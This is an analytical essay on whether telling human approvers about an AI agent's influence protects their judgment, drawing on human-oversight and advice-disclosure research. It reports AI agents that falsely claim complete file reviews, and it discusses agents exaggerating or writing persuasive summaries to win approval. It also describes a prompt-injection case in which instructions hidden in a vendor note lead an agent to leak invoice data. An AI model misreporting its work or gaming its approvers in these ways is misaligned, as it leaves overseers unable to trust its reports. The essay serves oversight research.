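# Does telling human approvers that an AI shaped their view protect their judgment?

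## How an AI can shape an approval, and what protection would mean

Human approval is a widely used safeguard on AI systems. The system proposes an action, a document or a decision, and nothing takes effect until a person, the approver, consents. The AI usually also gathers and condenses the material the approver reads, and often recommends an answer, so the approver judges the proposal largely through the AI's own account of it. An easy and popular remedy is disclosure, telling the approver about the source or likely bias of what they are reading. Whether disclosure protects the approver's judgment depends on how the AI influenced that judgment and on what counts as protection.

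Suppose an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) asks a finance officer at a mid-sized company to release $48,000 to a supplier. The agent had access to forty documents about the supplier and attached three of them (the invoice, the purchase order and a signed delivery note). It also wrote a four-line summary and recommended "approve". The officer's screen shows the summary first, with "Approve" preselected. One of the documents the agent didn't attach is an email in which the warehouse manager complains that a third of the goods never arrived.

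The officer is invented, but people already do this job. *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents* (Bramwell, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the finance-software company Ramp launched agents for coding, approving and paying invoices. According to Ramp's *AP just became autonomous*, the agents summarise a vendor's history, contract terms and earlier bills, then recommend approval or further review. Customers had accepted 90% of about 90,000 approval recommendations. According to Ramp's help pages, bills that the software creates automatically still go through the customer's human approvers, but the company promotes the product for its speed, saying that decision-makers "skim", then "decide and move on".

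Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the figure to justify handing most of these approvals to an automated check, which it did from August 2026. Users are still asked to approve some requests, and Anthropic still recommends that they review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

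### Four channels of influence

The agent in the example influenced the officer in four ways, and a disclosure may counteract one but not another.

The AI selected three of the forty documents, and nothing on the screen shows that it left any out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents leave material out, and whether they admit it, in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to take in whole. In 67.9% of runs, the agent never opened at least one of the files, though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

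Nobody had to approve anything based on those reviews, so the experiment shows how material goes missing but not how its absence affects an approver. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests that effect with 80 volunteers who approved or denied an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action approved 66 of 120 forbidden requests. Volunteers who also saw the exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of everything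 the agent had done approved 39 of 120.

An AI can shape an approval through its choice of words. "Delivery confirmed, minor discrepancies" and "driver's note signed, quantity in dispute" could both describe the same delivery. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much argumentative style alone can sway a reader. Their 369 participants each read a debate between two AIs over who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, heavier with jargon, looser in logic or differently arranged, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The true effect of ordinary wording may be smaller, because the researchers kept only rewrites that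 had already swayed at least one AI judge, and the longer versions included an extra supporting reason. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found that slant in a plain summary also has an effect. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health topics. AI summaries that stressed benefits and those that stressed harms shifted attitudes in opposite directions, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

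The AI's recommendation to "approve" adds no fact about the delivery, but it gives the finance officer an answer to agree with, and agreeing is less work than forming a view. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, and a bare verdict makes it more likely. The effect can be subtler than obedience, though. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of sixteen words, some alone and some with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw a recommendation said yes on less evidence than those who worked alone. An AI tool that laid out evidence without recommending anything produced no significant shift of that kind. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling true themes from false ones, but they needed no more evidence than the others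 before saying yes, so the finance officer's experience may not protect against this effect.

Finally, the agent set the order and the default. The officer saw the agent's summary before any document, and a view seen first influences later judgment even when the reader knows it is unreliable, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Xu and colleagues found that a summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than the same summary halfway down, though it made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Readers also often underestimate an AI summary's influence on them, as *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found with shoppers. The preselected "Approve" works more simply, because the officer can approve with one click but must give a reason to refuse.

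Selection, wording, order and default together make up the framing of the request, and the recommendation is added to that framing. Disclosure can most obviously be used to prompt discounting, which means giving advice less weight because of what one knows about its source. An officer can discount a recommendation by ignoring it. Wording is harder to discount, but the officer can open the delivery note and read it afresh. The officer cannot discount for the omission of the warehouse manager's email, because they do not know that the email exists. Being sceptical of the other three documents will help only if it leads the officer to search for more.

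### Three kinds of disclosure

Organisations' disclosures vary a good deal in how much information they give. The most basic is a source label, such as "An AI agent prepared this request." The officer learns from it who did the work, but not how well it was done. The officer must guess whether such agents make mistakes, how often, of what kind, and in which of the four channels.

A fallibility warning adds that the AI may be wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that providers of commercial chatbots routinely warn users that the system can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The officer now has a reason to check but still doesn't know where to look, or whether the likely mistake is paying a bad invoice or holding up a good one. An officer who takes the warning seriously might reasonably doubt every request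 a little more, including the valid ones.

A directional warning describes which way the agent leans, as in "This agent tends to present the case for payment and to leave out documents that count against it." This is much closer to an instruction, because it directs the officer to look for the missing documents. But the officer still doesn't know how strong the bias is or whether it affected this case, so they have to guess how much to correct for it and can easily correct too little or too much.

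A directional warning also needs evidence behind it. The results of Smyth and colleagues would support something like "agents that skip files usually do not mention it", but not "this agent favours payment", because they measured a lean towards looking thorough. There is also some reason to suspect a lean towards approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny. This is an argument from incentives in a position paper, so a company would have to test its own agent before printing the warning.

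### What counts as protection

A disclosure should be measured by its effect on approvers' decisions, which determine the invoices the company pays, rather than by whether approvers trust the AI less after reading it. An officer can report less trust in a questionnaire and still release exactly the same payments, particularly if the officer has not noticed the AI's influence. Lower trust is also not always an improvement, because an officer who ignores an agent that is usually right may do worse.

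A higher refusal rate is no better as a measure, because an officer who refuses every request will never release a faulty payment, but the suppliers will stop delivering. A company wants fewer faulty proposals to pass without many more sound ones being refused. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted approvals of legitimate requests as well as forbidden ones, since an interface can cut unsafe approvals "simply by making reviewers reject everything". Their most elaborate interface showed the facts in the full log and a sentence stating the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps and the pending one. Compared with the conventional prompt, it cut approvals of forbidden requests from 66 to 29 out of 120, while approvals of legitimate requests fell from 110 to 103. That is a good tradeoff by most standards, although most of the gain came from showing more facts and not from the added sentence.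 Half of the requests in the study were also forbidden, a far higher share than a finance officer would meet.

For the same reason, we can learn little from an approval rate. Ramp's 90% acceptance rate is consistent with excellent recommendations and careful approvers, but also with approvers who had stopped reading. To tell which happened, somebody has to know which of the bills were faulty.

Researchers on human oversight distinguish between discrimination and threshold, two concepts from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Suppose that every request raises some doubt in the officer's mind. Faulty requests raise more on average, but the two groups overlap because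 some sound invoices look odd and some fraudulent ones look flawless. Discrimination is how well the officer tells sound requests from faulty ones, or how far apart the two groups lie. The threshold is how much doubt the officer needs before refusing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes the threshold as the point at which overseers decide that the evidence they have accumulated from cues justifies stepping in.

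Discrimination and the threshold can change independently. An officer who learns to compare delivery notes with warehouse records improves their discrimination. An officer whose manager has just shouted about a bad payment will probably refuse at a lower level of doubt, but is no better at spotting the next bad payment. In Benk and Miller's study, only the threshold appears to have moved. Participants said yes more readily when they had a recommendation, but neither discrimination nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models rather than people did the overseeing, relies on the same point, that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish an overseer whose discrimination has improved from one who has become more suspicious.

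An invented example shows how hard it is to tell the two apart by eye. The finance officer handles 1,000 payment requests, 900 sound and 100 faulty, under each of three arrangements: without the AI, with the AI's case for approving each payment, and with that case plus a warning.

| Arrangement | Faulty requests approved (of 100) | Sound requests refused (of 900) | Mistakes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
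| Unaided | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| With the AI's favourable case | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| With the AI's case and a warning | 44 | 45 | 89 |

The AI's favourable case produces the fewest total mistakes of the three arrangements, 78 compared with 120 for the unaided officer, but it also doubles the number of faulty payments that go out. Because sound requests are much more common than faulty ones, anything that makes the officer more willing to approve will tend to reduce total mistakes.

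The warning then reduces faulty approvals from 60 to 44, but the officer also refuses 27 more sound requests. If a faulty payment costs the company the whole sum and refusing a sound request only delays it by a day, the company may be very happy with that. But this doesn't show that the warning protected the officer's judgment. Perhaps the officer, once warned, looked for the warehouse manager's email and now sees differences that the AI's summary had hidden. Or perhaps the officer still reads exactly what the AI provides and has merely become stricter.

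The officer is clearly not refusing at random, because stopping 16 of the 60 faulty payments by chance would have meant turning away about 235 additional sound ones, not 27. But this result fits both explanations, since a stricter officer would also do better than chance. Such an officer would turn away the most doubtful-looking requests first, and those contain more than their share of the faulty ones.

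If the officer only became stricter, the company could have got the same result by telling the officer to refuse when in doubt, and an agent could undo that result by arguing its case a little harder. The counts in the table are enough to decide between the two explanations, but only with a calculation that uses both kinds of mistake.

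## How advisers behave once their bias is disclosed

A warning can change how the adviser behaves as well as how the approver reads the advice. Suppose a company warns its finance officer that the payment agent leans towards approval, and the agent then argues more strongly for payment. The officer has to correct for more bias than the warning described. Psychologists and economists have looked for this reaction in human advisers with a conflict of interest, who gain if the people they advise make choices that may not serve those people's own interests. In several experiments, advisers gave worse advice once they had to disclose the conflict. In others they gave better advice, either because they could avoid the conflict or because their profession expects them to put clients first.

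### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to show that disclosure can make matters worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full procedure and figures. The participants were 147 Carnegie Mellon University students, each of whom was either an adviser or an estimator for all six rounds. In each round, the advisers examined a jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled these reports and gave one to each estimator. The estimators then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and wrote down their own estimates.

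Estimators earned $5.00 if they came within 50 cents of the true value, and less the further off they were, down to nothing for an error above $5. Advisers with aligned incentives were paid on the same scale, so they gained when the estimator was accurate. The other advisers had a conflict of interest: they earned more the further the estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for an overshoot of more than $5. Half of these conflicts were not disclosed. In the other half, estimators saw a note in large bold type, directly under the adviser's suggestion, saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was. Advisers also earned a bonus for recording an accurate private estimate, which let the researchers compare what advisers believed with what they recommended.

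| Average per round | Aligned incentives | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's absolute error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
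| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, from $20.16 to $24.16. Estimators did treat the disclosed advice with more suspicion, and the gap between suggestion and estimate widened from $5.17 to $7.64. But that is only about $2.50 of extra discounting, against $4.00 of extra exaggeration, so the average estimate went up by $1.33 when it should have stayed put or come down. (The figures do not subtract exactly because the gap counts estimates above the suggestion as well as below it.)

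Estimators also made larger errors with disclosure, averaging $6.69 compared with $5.14 without it. This was only partly because their estimates were higher. The estimates also appeared more scattered, as one would expect if people who distrust their adviser rely on their own ten-second look at a jar, or disagree about how much to subtract from the advice.

The evidence that disclosure cost the estimators money is weaker. They earned 34 cents less per round, with a p-value of .052, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 5% of the time if disclosure had no effect. Researchers conventionally require a p-value below .05. The increases in the advisers' exaggeration and the estimators' errors met that standard, but the estimators' loss, the advisers' gain (p = .07), the wider gap (p = .11) and the higher estimates (p = .19) did not.

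People undervalued the jars, which is a more awkward problem. The jars held $18.16 on average, but the private estimates of advisers with no reason to lie averaged $15.62. Those advisers valued the fullest jar at $18.39 when it held $27.06. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further off. Estimators with honest advisers made errors about as large as those whose advisers had a hidden conflict of interest. Estimators who saw the disclosure gave an almost exactly correct average of $18.14, but their individual estimates were the least accurate.

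Cain tried to correct for this by recalculating the results as if each jar were worth what the honest advisers thought. The average error then rose from $3.41 with aligned incentives to $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one, and the estimators' loss from disclosure became significant. This is a reasonable check, but it depends on values that the jars did not have.

### House prices, dots and reputations

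In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) followed up with a study in which people estimated house prices, a task they were better at. In the version in Cain's dissertation, 261 people took part, and the estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. They had a photograph, a map and a page of facts about each house, and as much time as they wanted. Advisers had all of this plus the tax-assessed value and the prices of comparable homes. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses and learned the true price after the second and third, which gave them some chance of catching a dishonest adviser. Advisers with a disclosed conflict had to write out by hand that their pay depended on how high the estimate was.

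Advisers with aligned incentives overvalued three of the four houses, so exaggeration no longer helped estimators by accident. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,138 when their conflict was undisclosed and $255,394 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the undisclosed advice by about $11,200 and the disclosed advice by about $25,600. This time the extra discounting was statistically significant and generally moved estimates towards the truth, but it fell about $5,000 short of the extra exaggeration. Estimators earned $1.86 per house with aligned advisers, $1.37 with advisers whose conflict was undisclosed, and $0.87 with advisers whose conflict was disclosed. Disclosure cut their earnings by more than a third, a statistically significant loss.

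Sunita Sah, a behavioural scientist at Cornell University, later ran a direct replication of the house-price study. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed how much estimators discounted the advice, how accurate they were, or their average estimates. When she pooled the two studies, however, estimators were financially worse off with disclosure. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as successful. That is a fair description of the result for advisers, but the harm to estimators is less certain.

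Coins and houses are hard to value, so some of the exaggeration may have been honest error. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) removed that possibility by showing 97 advisers a grid of 900 dots and telling them that exactly 409 were filled. The person each one advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing the number filled to within ten. Advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. A third of the advisers gave misleadingly high advice when their conflict was hidden, and two thirds did so when they had to disclose it. The average overstatement rose from 29 dots to 92. The average guess rose from 14 dots too high to 100 too high, so on average the people who received the disclosure did not protect themselves at all.

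These advisers risked little if they were caught. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, tested whether the power to punish advisers could offset the harm from disclosure. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, report that outcomes improved in that study, but that the penalties were as severe as a malpractice claim. They tested a milder and more common kind of discipline, in which clients rated their advisers from one to five stars and later clients used the ratings to choose an adviser. Each adviser estimated the value of two jars of coins and earned a bonus if the client took jar A.

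When the bonus was hidden, advisers valued a jar no higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B, so the ratings seem to have prevented bias. Once clients knew about the bonus, advisers valued the same jar 52 cents higher when it was jar A. This is a small bias for jars worth almost $18, and there were only 36 advisers. The difference was significant in a simple comparison (p = .01) but not in a stricter analysis that accounted for repeated answers from the same adviser (p = .099). Reputation probably limits how much advisers exaggerate after a disclosure, but it may not prevent them from exaggerating at all.

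### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect. An adviser who wants the estimator to write $20, and who expects a warned estimator to subtract $5, will suggest $25. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading an estimator because the estimator has been warned. Only strategic exaggeration requires the adviser to predict how the estimator will react.

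Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) acknowledge in *The Limits of Transparency* that strategic exaggeration is a little odd as a theory of selfish behaviour. If exaggerating more benefits an adviser, one without scruples should have exaggerated to the limit before disclosure. The theory works better if something held the adviser back, such as guilt or a fear that estimators would ignore a wild claim. But if advisers fear being ignored, disclosure could just as well make them more careful, since a warned estimator is quicker to dismiss an extreme number.

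In one of the 2011 studies, many of the advisers who changed their advice after a disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group toned it down because they expected warned readers to discount advice that was too obviously inflated, which Loewenstein and colleagues call strategic restraint. A separate study tested moral licensing by asking people to judge advice that someone had biased in order to mislead. They considered it less unethical if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues describe this as strong evidence for moral licensing. It is good evidence that people hold this attitude, but the participants were judging an adviser rather than giving advice themselves, so the study doesn't show how much of the extra $4.00 in the coin-jar experiment came from an eased conscience.

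Most people may also not plan around a suspicious reader. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, studied senders who shared the reader's goals but whose reader was wary of them. Most senders communicated poorly, and many used a strategy that would have been best only with a trusting reader, mainly because they didn't think through how the reader would respond. Prompting them to do so helped. These senders had no motive to mislead, so the comparison with conflicted advisers is loose. Still, if people often forget to allow for a reader's suspicion, strategic exaggeration is unlikely to fully explain how advisers behave after disclosure.

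### When disclosure makes advice better

Most of the advisers described so far were students or other volunteers playing a part. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) compared such volunteers with practising financial and medical advisers, again with real money creating the conflict. Among the volunteers, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial settings and reduce it in medical ones. Among the professionals, disclosure typically reduced bias in both fields.

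Sah argues that disclosure reminds advisers of what people in their position are supposed to do. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Calories and conflict* (2021) says it prompts them to ask, "What does a person like me do in a situation such as this?" A doctor's answer is to put the patient first, but a student pretending to sell houses has only a stereotype to go on. Sah suggested in an interview for *When conflict of interest disclosures backfire*, a podcast from the Australian government behavioural economics team BETA, that the stereotype of an estate agent makes self-interest seem appropriate. This would explain why disclosure increased bias in the house-price study, where volunteers played the adviser, but typically reduced it among the practising financial and medical advisers Sah tested.

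The norms account is compatible with moral licensing, which may be what happens where self-interest is the norm. But it means we can't assume the coin-jar result holds for disclosure in general.

Disclosure helps more clearly when advisers can refuse the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein repeated the dots experiment with 101 new advisers, who could choose to earn $5 if the other person's guess was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When the choice would stay hidden, 63% chose the $10 option, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

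A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave similar results. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and about 24% when advisers could decide whether to disclose. When given that choice, every adviser who had refused the conflict chose to say so. Correct guesses rose from 30% without disclosure to just over 50% with either kind of disclosure.

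This protection came from a change in which advisers had a reason to mislead, not from people becoming better at discounting advice, which they had failed to do in the first dots experiment. Advisers who accepted the conflict despite disclosure were no more honest. In the third experiment, they overstated the number by 146 dots, compared with 144 for advisers whose conflict was not disclosed. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that moral licensing may not affect people who choose a conflict, because they cannot tell themselves that they had no choice. It may also be that the people who accept a conflict they must disclose are the least scrupulous and would have exaggerated anyway.

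Sah (2023) notes in *The paradox of disclosure* that advisers are more likely to avoid a conflict of interest if they know before accepting it that they will have to disclose it. But disclosure often comes long after that decision, and some conflicts are unavoidable.

### What may carry over to an AI

All of these advisers were people, so we can only infer how the results apply to AI. One human adviser has the conflict of interest, knows about the disclosure and writes the advice. When an AI prepares a request, those roles are divided among the model that writes it, the developer that trained the model, and the operator (the company that deploys the model and decides what the approver sees). A disclosure could affect each of them differently.

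A model can react to a warning only if it has information about it. If the company's software adds a banner to the finance officer's screen after the agent has finished, the banner should have no effect on the agent's summary. But the agent could react to the banner if the company mentions it in the agent's instructions, or if the agent has access to earlier refusals in which officers cited it.

An agent that knows the officer has been warned could plausibly start to exaggerate strategically. It would need only a goal of getting payments approved and a reasonable prediction of how a warned officer reads its advice, not greed. A model might also show something like moral licensing, even without a conscience, because it learns from human writing, in which people who have declared an interest often go on to argue for it.

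Sah's results on norms raise the more hopeful possibility that mentioning a known bias would prompt the agent to give a more balanced account. If models resemble Sah's volunteers, this will depend largely on the role that the instructions describe. An agent told to "get this invoice paid" may act as an advocate, while one told to "brief the officer on whether to pay" may act as an adviser who serves the reader. Asking the agent to consider how a wary officer will respond could help or harm the officer's judgment. It helped Ballyk's well-meaning senders, but it might also help an agent that leans towards payment to exaggerate more effectively.

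The company can test which of these will happen. In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure changed the adviser's situation and the estimator's at the same time, but with an AI the two are easy to separate. Without involving an officer, the company can give the agent the same forty documents twice, mention the banner in its instructions in only one of the two runs, and compare which documents the agent attaches and how strongly it recommends payment. It would need to repeat this over many invoices, since a model's output varies from run to run. Until it has done so, the cautious choice is to show the banner to the officer and leave it out of the agent's instructions.

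Hiding the warning from the agent would not help if the developer trains it on approval rates. In the invented figures for the finance officer, the officer approved 942 of 1,000 requests after reading the AI's favourable case, and 899 when a warning was added. Training would reward the summaries that win approval despite the warning, and later versions of the agent would write more like them. The approval rate could climb back to 94% with the warning still on the screen. The result would look like strategic exaggeration, even though the agent had no information about the warning and nobody at the developer intended to defeat it.

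The approval rate might also recover for good reasons. The agent might learn to settle a disputed delivery before asking for payment, or to stop proposing doubtful payments. Approval rates alone would not show whether this had happened or the agent had only become more persuasive. This adds to Mitchell and colleagues' worry that training on approvals will produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. A developer could instead reward the agent according to whether each payment later proved sound. This is closer to the aligned condition in the coin-jar experiment, where advisers' suggestions stayed within a dollar of their private estimates on average. It also takes more work, because somebody has to find out which payments were sound, including those the officer refused.

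The developer is therefore in much the same position as the advisers who could refuse a conflict, whereas the model cannot choose what its training rewards. A disclosure rule might persuade some developers to give up approval-based training, but only if the disclosure had to mention it. A developer embarrassed to disclose "The developer trained this agent to win approvals" could avoid doing so by training the agent differently, but "An AI agent prepared this request" would appear regardless of the training. The rule would also need to be in place before training starts.

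A company may not respond as the volunteers did. Most of the volunteers who refused a conflict in the second dots experiment gave ethical reasons, and only a few dollars were at stake. But companies do sometimes improve what they must publish. Sah and Loewenstein cite Los Angeles restaurants, which became cleaner after they had to display hygiene grades, and car manufacturers, which changed their designs after rollover ratings were published. In both cases customers could compare one company with another. An officer assigned a single payment agent cannot make that comparison, but the people who choose the software could.

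The operator, the company that deploys the agent, may feel that a label fulfils its duty. Sah argues that disclosure appeals to advisers partly because it relieves them of guilt or liability while letting them carry on as before, and that relying on it too heavily makes people complacent. Sah is writing about professionals and policymakers, and does not measure the effect. The closest evidence is the 2011 study in which people judged misleading advice to be less unethical after a disclosure. If managers think the same way, they may become more tolerant of an agent that omits documents once the officer's screen shows a warning about it.

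Managers would also have a financial reason to rely on the label, since it is only a line of text, while checking which documents the agent left out takes staff time every week. The norms account suggests that the effect would vary between companies. A finance department that takes pride in catching bad invoices might respond to a warning about the agent by checking more, but one that judges its staff by how quickly they clear the queue might use the warning as a reason to drop the checks it already has. The officer could then be less well protected than before the label was added.

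## How people respond to advice from someone who has disclosed a bias

A company that discloses an adviser's bias wants people to rely less on the advice. People discounted the advice too little in the coin-jar experiment and didn't discount it at all in the first dots experiment, but they had seen much less than their advisers and had little other information. In later experiments, people had all the information they needed to see that the advice was bad, yet disclosure made them more likely to follow it.

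### The two lotteries

In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) put 240 members of the public into pairs of strangers at a truck parked in Pittsburgh. Each pair had an adviser and a chooser. The chooser had to pick one of two lotteries, then roll a die for one of its prizes. Lottery A offered a $20 voucher, two $5 vouchers and some snacks, while lottery B offered three $5 vouchers and some snacks. Of 49 people the researchers asked beforehand, 98% preferred A.

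In 93 of the 120 pairs the adviser had a conflict of interest, because they would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked lottery B. The adviser recommended a lottery on a written form, gave reasons and handed the form to the chooser. The form also listed every prize, so the chooser knew as much about the lotteries as the adviser did. The chooser then circled A or B while the adviser watched. The researchers told some of the advisers with a conflict not to mention it and required the rest to copy out a statement explaining it, which ended "so it is in my interest that you choose die B".

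Most of the conflicted advisers recommended B, the worse option, whether or not they had to disclose their conflict. Of the choosers who received that advice, 53% followed it when the conflict was hidden and 81% when it was disclosed. Among choosers whose adviser had no conflict, 93% picked A.

The second experiment raised the stakes for 124 people, mostly students, in Durham, North Carolina. Lottery A now had a top prize of $50, and the gap in value between the lotteries was twice as large. Only 36% of choosers followed the bad advice without disclosure, probably because it now cost them more, but 82% followed it with disclosure.

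| Choosers whose adviser recommended lottery B | First experiment, hidden | First experiment, disclosed | Second experiment, hidden | Second experiment, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose lottery B | 53% | 81% | 36% | 82% |
| Trust in the adviser (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.86 | 3.12 | 2.48 |
| Wanted to help the adviser (1 to 5) | 3.03 | 3.44 | 2.84 | 3.54 |
| Uncomfortable refusing (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 3.14 | 2.44 | 3.39 |

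Disclosure made a statistically significant difference on every row in both experiments. Fewer people trusted that the adviser had put their interests first, but people still did what the adviser wanted.

For some choosers, picking lottery B may well have been generosity rather than a mistake, but a good number seem to have given in to pressure. Going by face value, picking B in the second experiment cost a chooser about $5 on average and won the adviser a roll worth at least $7.50. A generous person might gladly accept that trade once they knew about it, but Sah and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that generosity explains the result. In the first experiment, choosers who saw the disclosure were less pleased with their choice than those who did not. They also rated their advisers as no more honest, so they were probably not rewarding candour. In a later experiment, many choosers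 who had picked B in front of the adviser switched to A after the adviser left.

The advisers could also write their own reasons, and those who had disclosed a bias may have argued harder for B. They reported recommending it no more strongly than the other advisers did, though people can misjudge how strongly they recommend something.

### Two kinds of social pressure

Sah and colleagues call one source of this pressure the panhandler effect, after the American word for a street beggar. An adviser who says "I get a prize if you choose B" is giving a warning, but the person being advised can easily hear it as "please choose B". The adviser knows that the person has heard it, so choosing A means openly refusing a request.

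The other pressure is a fear of insulting the adviser. Suppose a doctor recommends a clinical trial and the patient would rather stay on their current drug, perhaps because they dislike risk. Once the doctor mentions receiving a fee for each patient who enrols, declining can look like an accusation of corruption. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) named this fear and tried to distinguish it from the panhandler effect. A used-car seller who mentions a sales quota may make a customer feel obliged to help, but the customer needn't worry about seeming distrustful, because nobody expects them to trust a car seller. A patient is unlikely to feel any duty to raise their doctor's income but may badly want to avoid offending the doctor.

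In three experiments, people imagined being a patient and listened to a recorded doctor. In all three, disclosing a conflict of interest lowered trust and made people more worried that refusing the advice would suggest they thought the doctor was biased. Disclosure never increased their desire to help the doctor, which supports the idea that this desire and the worry about refusing are separate pressures. It also did not make people more willing to follow the advice. Intentions barely changed among the 112 people in the first experiment. In the other two, with 785 and 485 people, those who heard about a conflict said they would be less likely to do as the doctor recommended, which is what disclosure is supposed to achieve.

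*Insinuation Anxiety* suggests that people who only imagine refusing advice underestimate how awkward it would feel, so its fourth experiment gave 253 ferry passengers a real choice. A man offered them $5 to fill in a short survey, and afterwards they could keep the money or swap it for a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average of $4.72. When he gave no advice, 8% chose the lottery, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he also said that he would get a small bonus if they picked it, 42% did. When he mentioned the lottery's risk instead of his bonus, 17% did, so the increase did not come from his simply saying more.

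The ferry passengers who took the lottery gave up only 28 cents on average. The man also knew which passengers he was disclosing to and may have behaved a little differently with them, even though he had a script. Both pressures probably affected the passengers, since the encounter resembled a sale. Taken with the medical scenarios, the experiment suggests that social pressure can outweigh distrust when the adviser is present and people lose little by giving in. It is weaker evidence about decisions with serious consequences, particularly those people make alone.

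### Why warned people discount too little

In the coin-jar experiment, estimators discounted the advice too little, probably in part because of anchoring. People rarely have a ready answer to a question such as what a jar of coins is worth, so they form one on the spot and can start from a number they have just seen. Social pressure cannot explain much of the result, because the advisers and estimators were anonymous.

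In an experiment Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and said whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it. They then guessed the actual year. Their guesses followed their phone numbers, although nobody could have thought that a phone number was evidence about Attila. Cain and Banker (2020) point out in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that clearly telling people a number is random does not remove its influence.

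Knowing that somebody chose a number to sway them does not seem to protect people either. Cain cites a mock trial in which the plaintiff's side asked for either between $15 million and $50 million in damages or between $50 million and $150 million. The judge had instructed jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median award was $15 million after the lower request and $50 million after the higher one.

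Cain and Moore tested warnings about anchors directly, in an unpublished experiment that takes up one paragraph of Cain's dissertation. They asked 112 students a series of factual questions, with a chance to win $100 for accurate answers. Before answering, each student considered a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. For the population of the United States, then 281 million, the suggestions were 422 million and 141 million. The students also read one of four warnings:

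- the suggestions came from someone trying to get a high answer;
- they came from someone trying to get a low answer;
- they were random;
- they came from someone who "may have been trying" to influence the answer one way or another.

The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings, vague or directional, had a significant effect. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing the two kinds of warning. But with only about 28 students per warning, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Cain and Moore also combined every warning with both high and low suggestions, so some students read that a figure far below the truth came from someone who wanted them to answer high. An accurate directional warning might do better.

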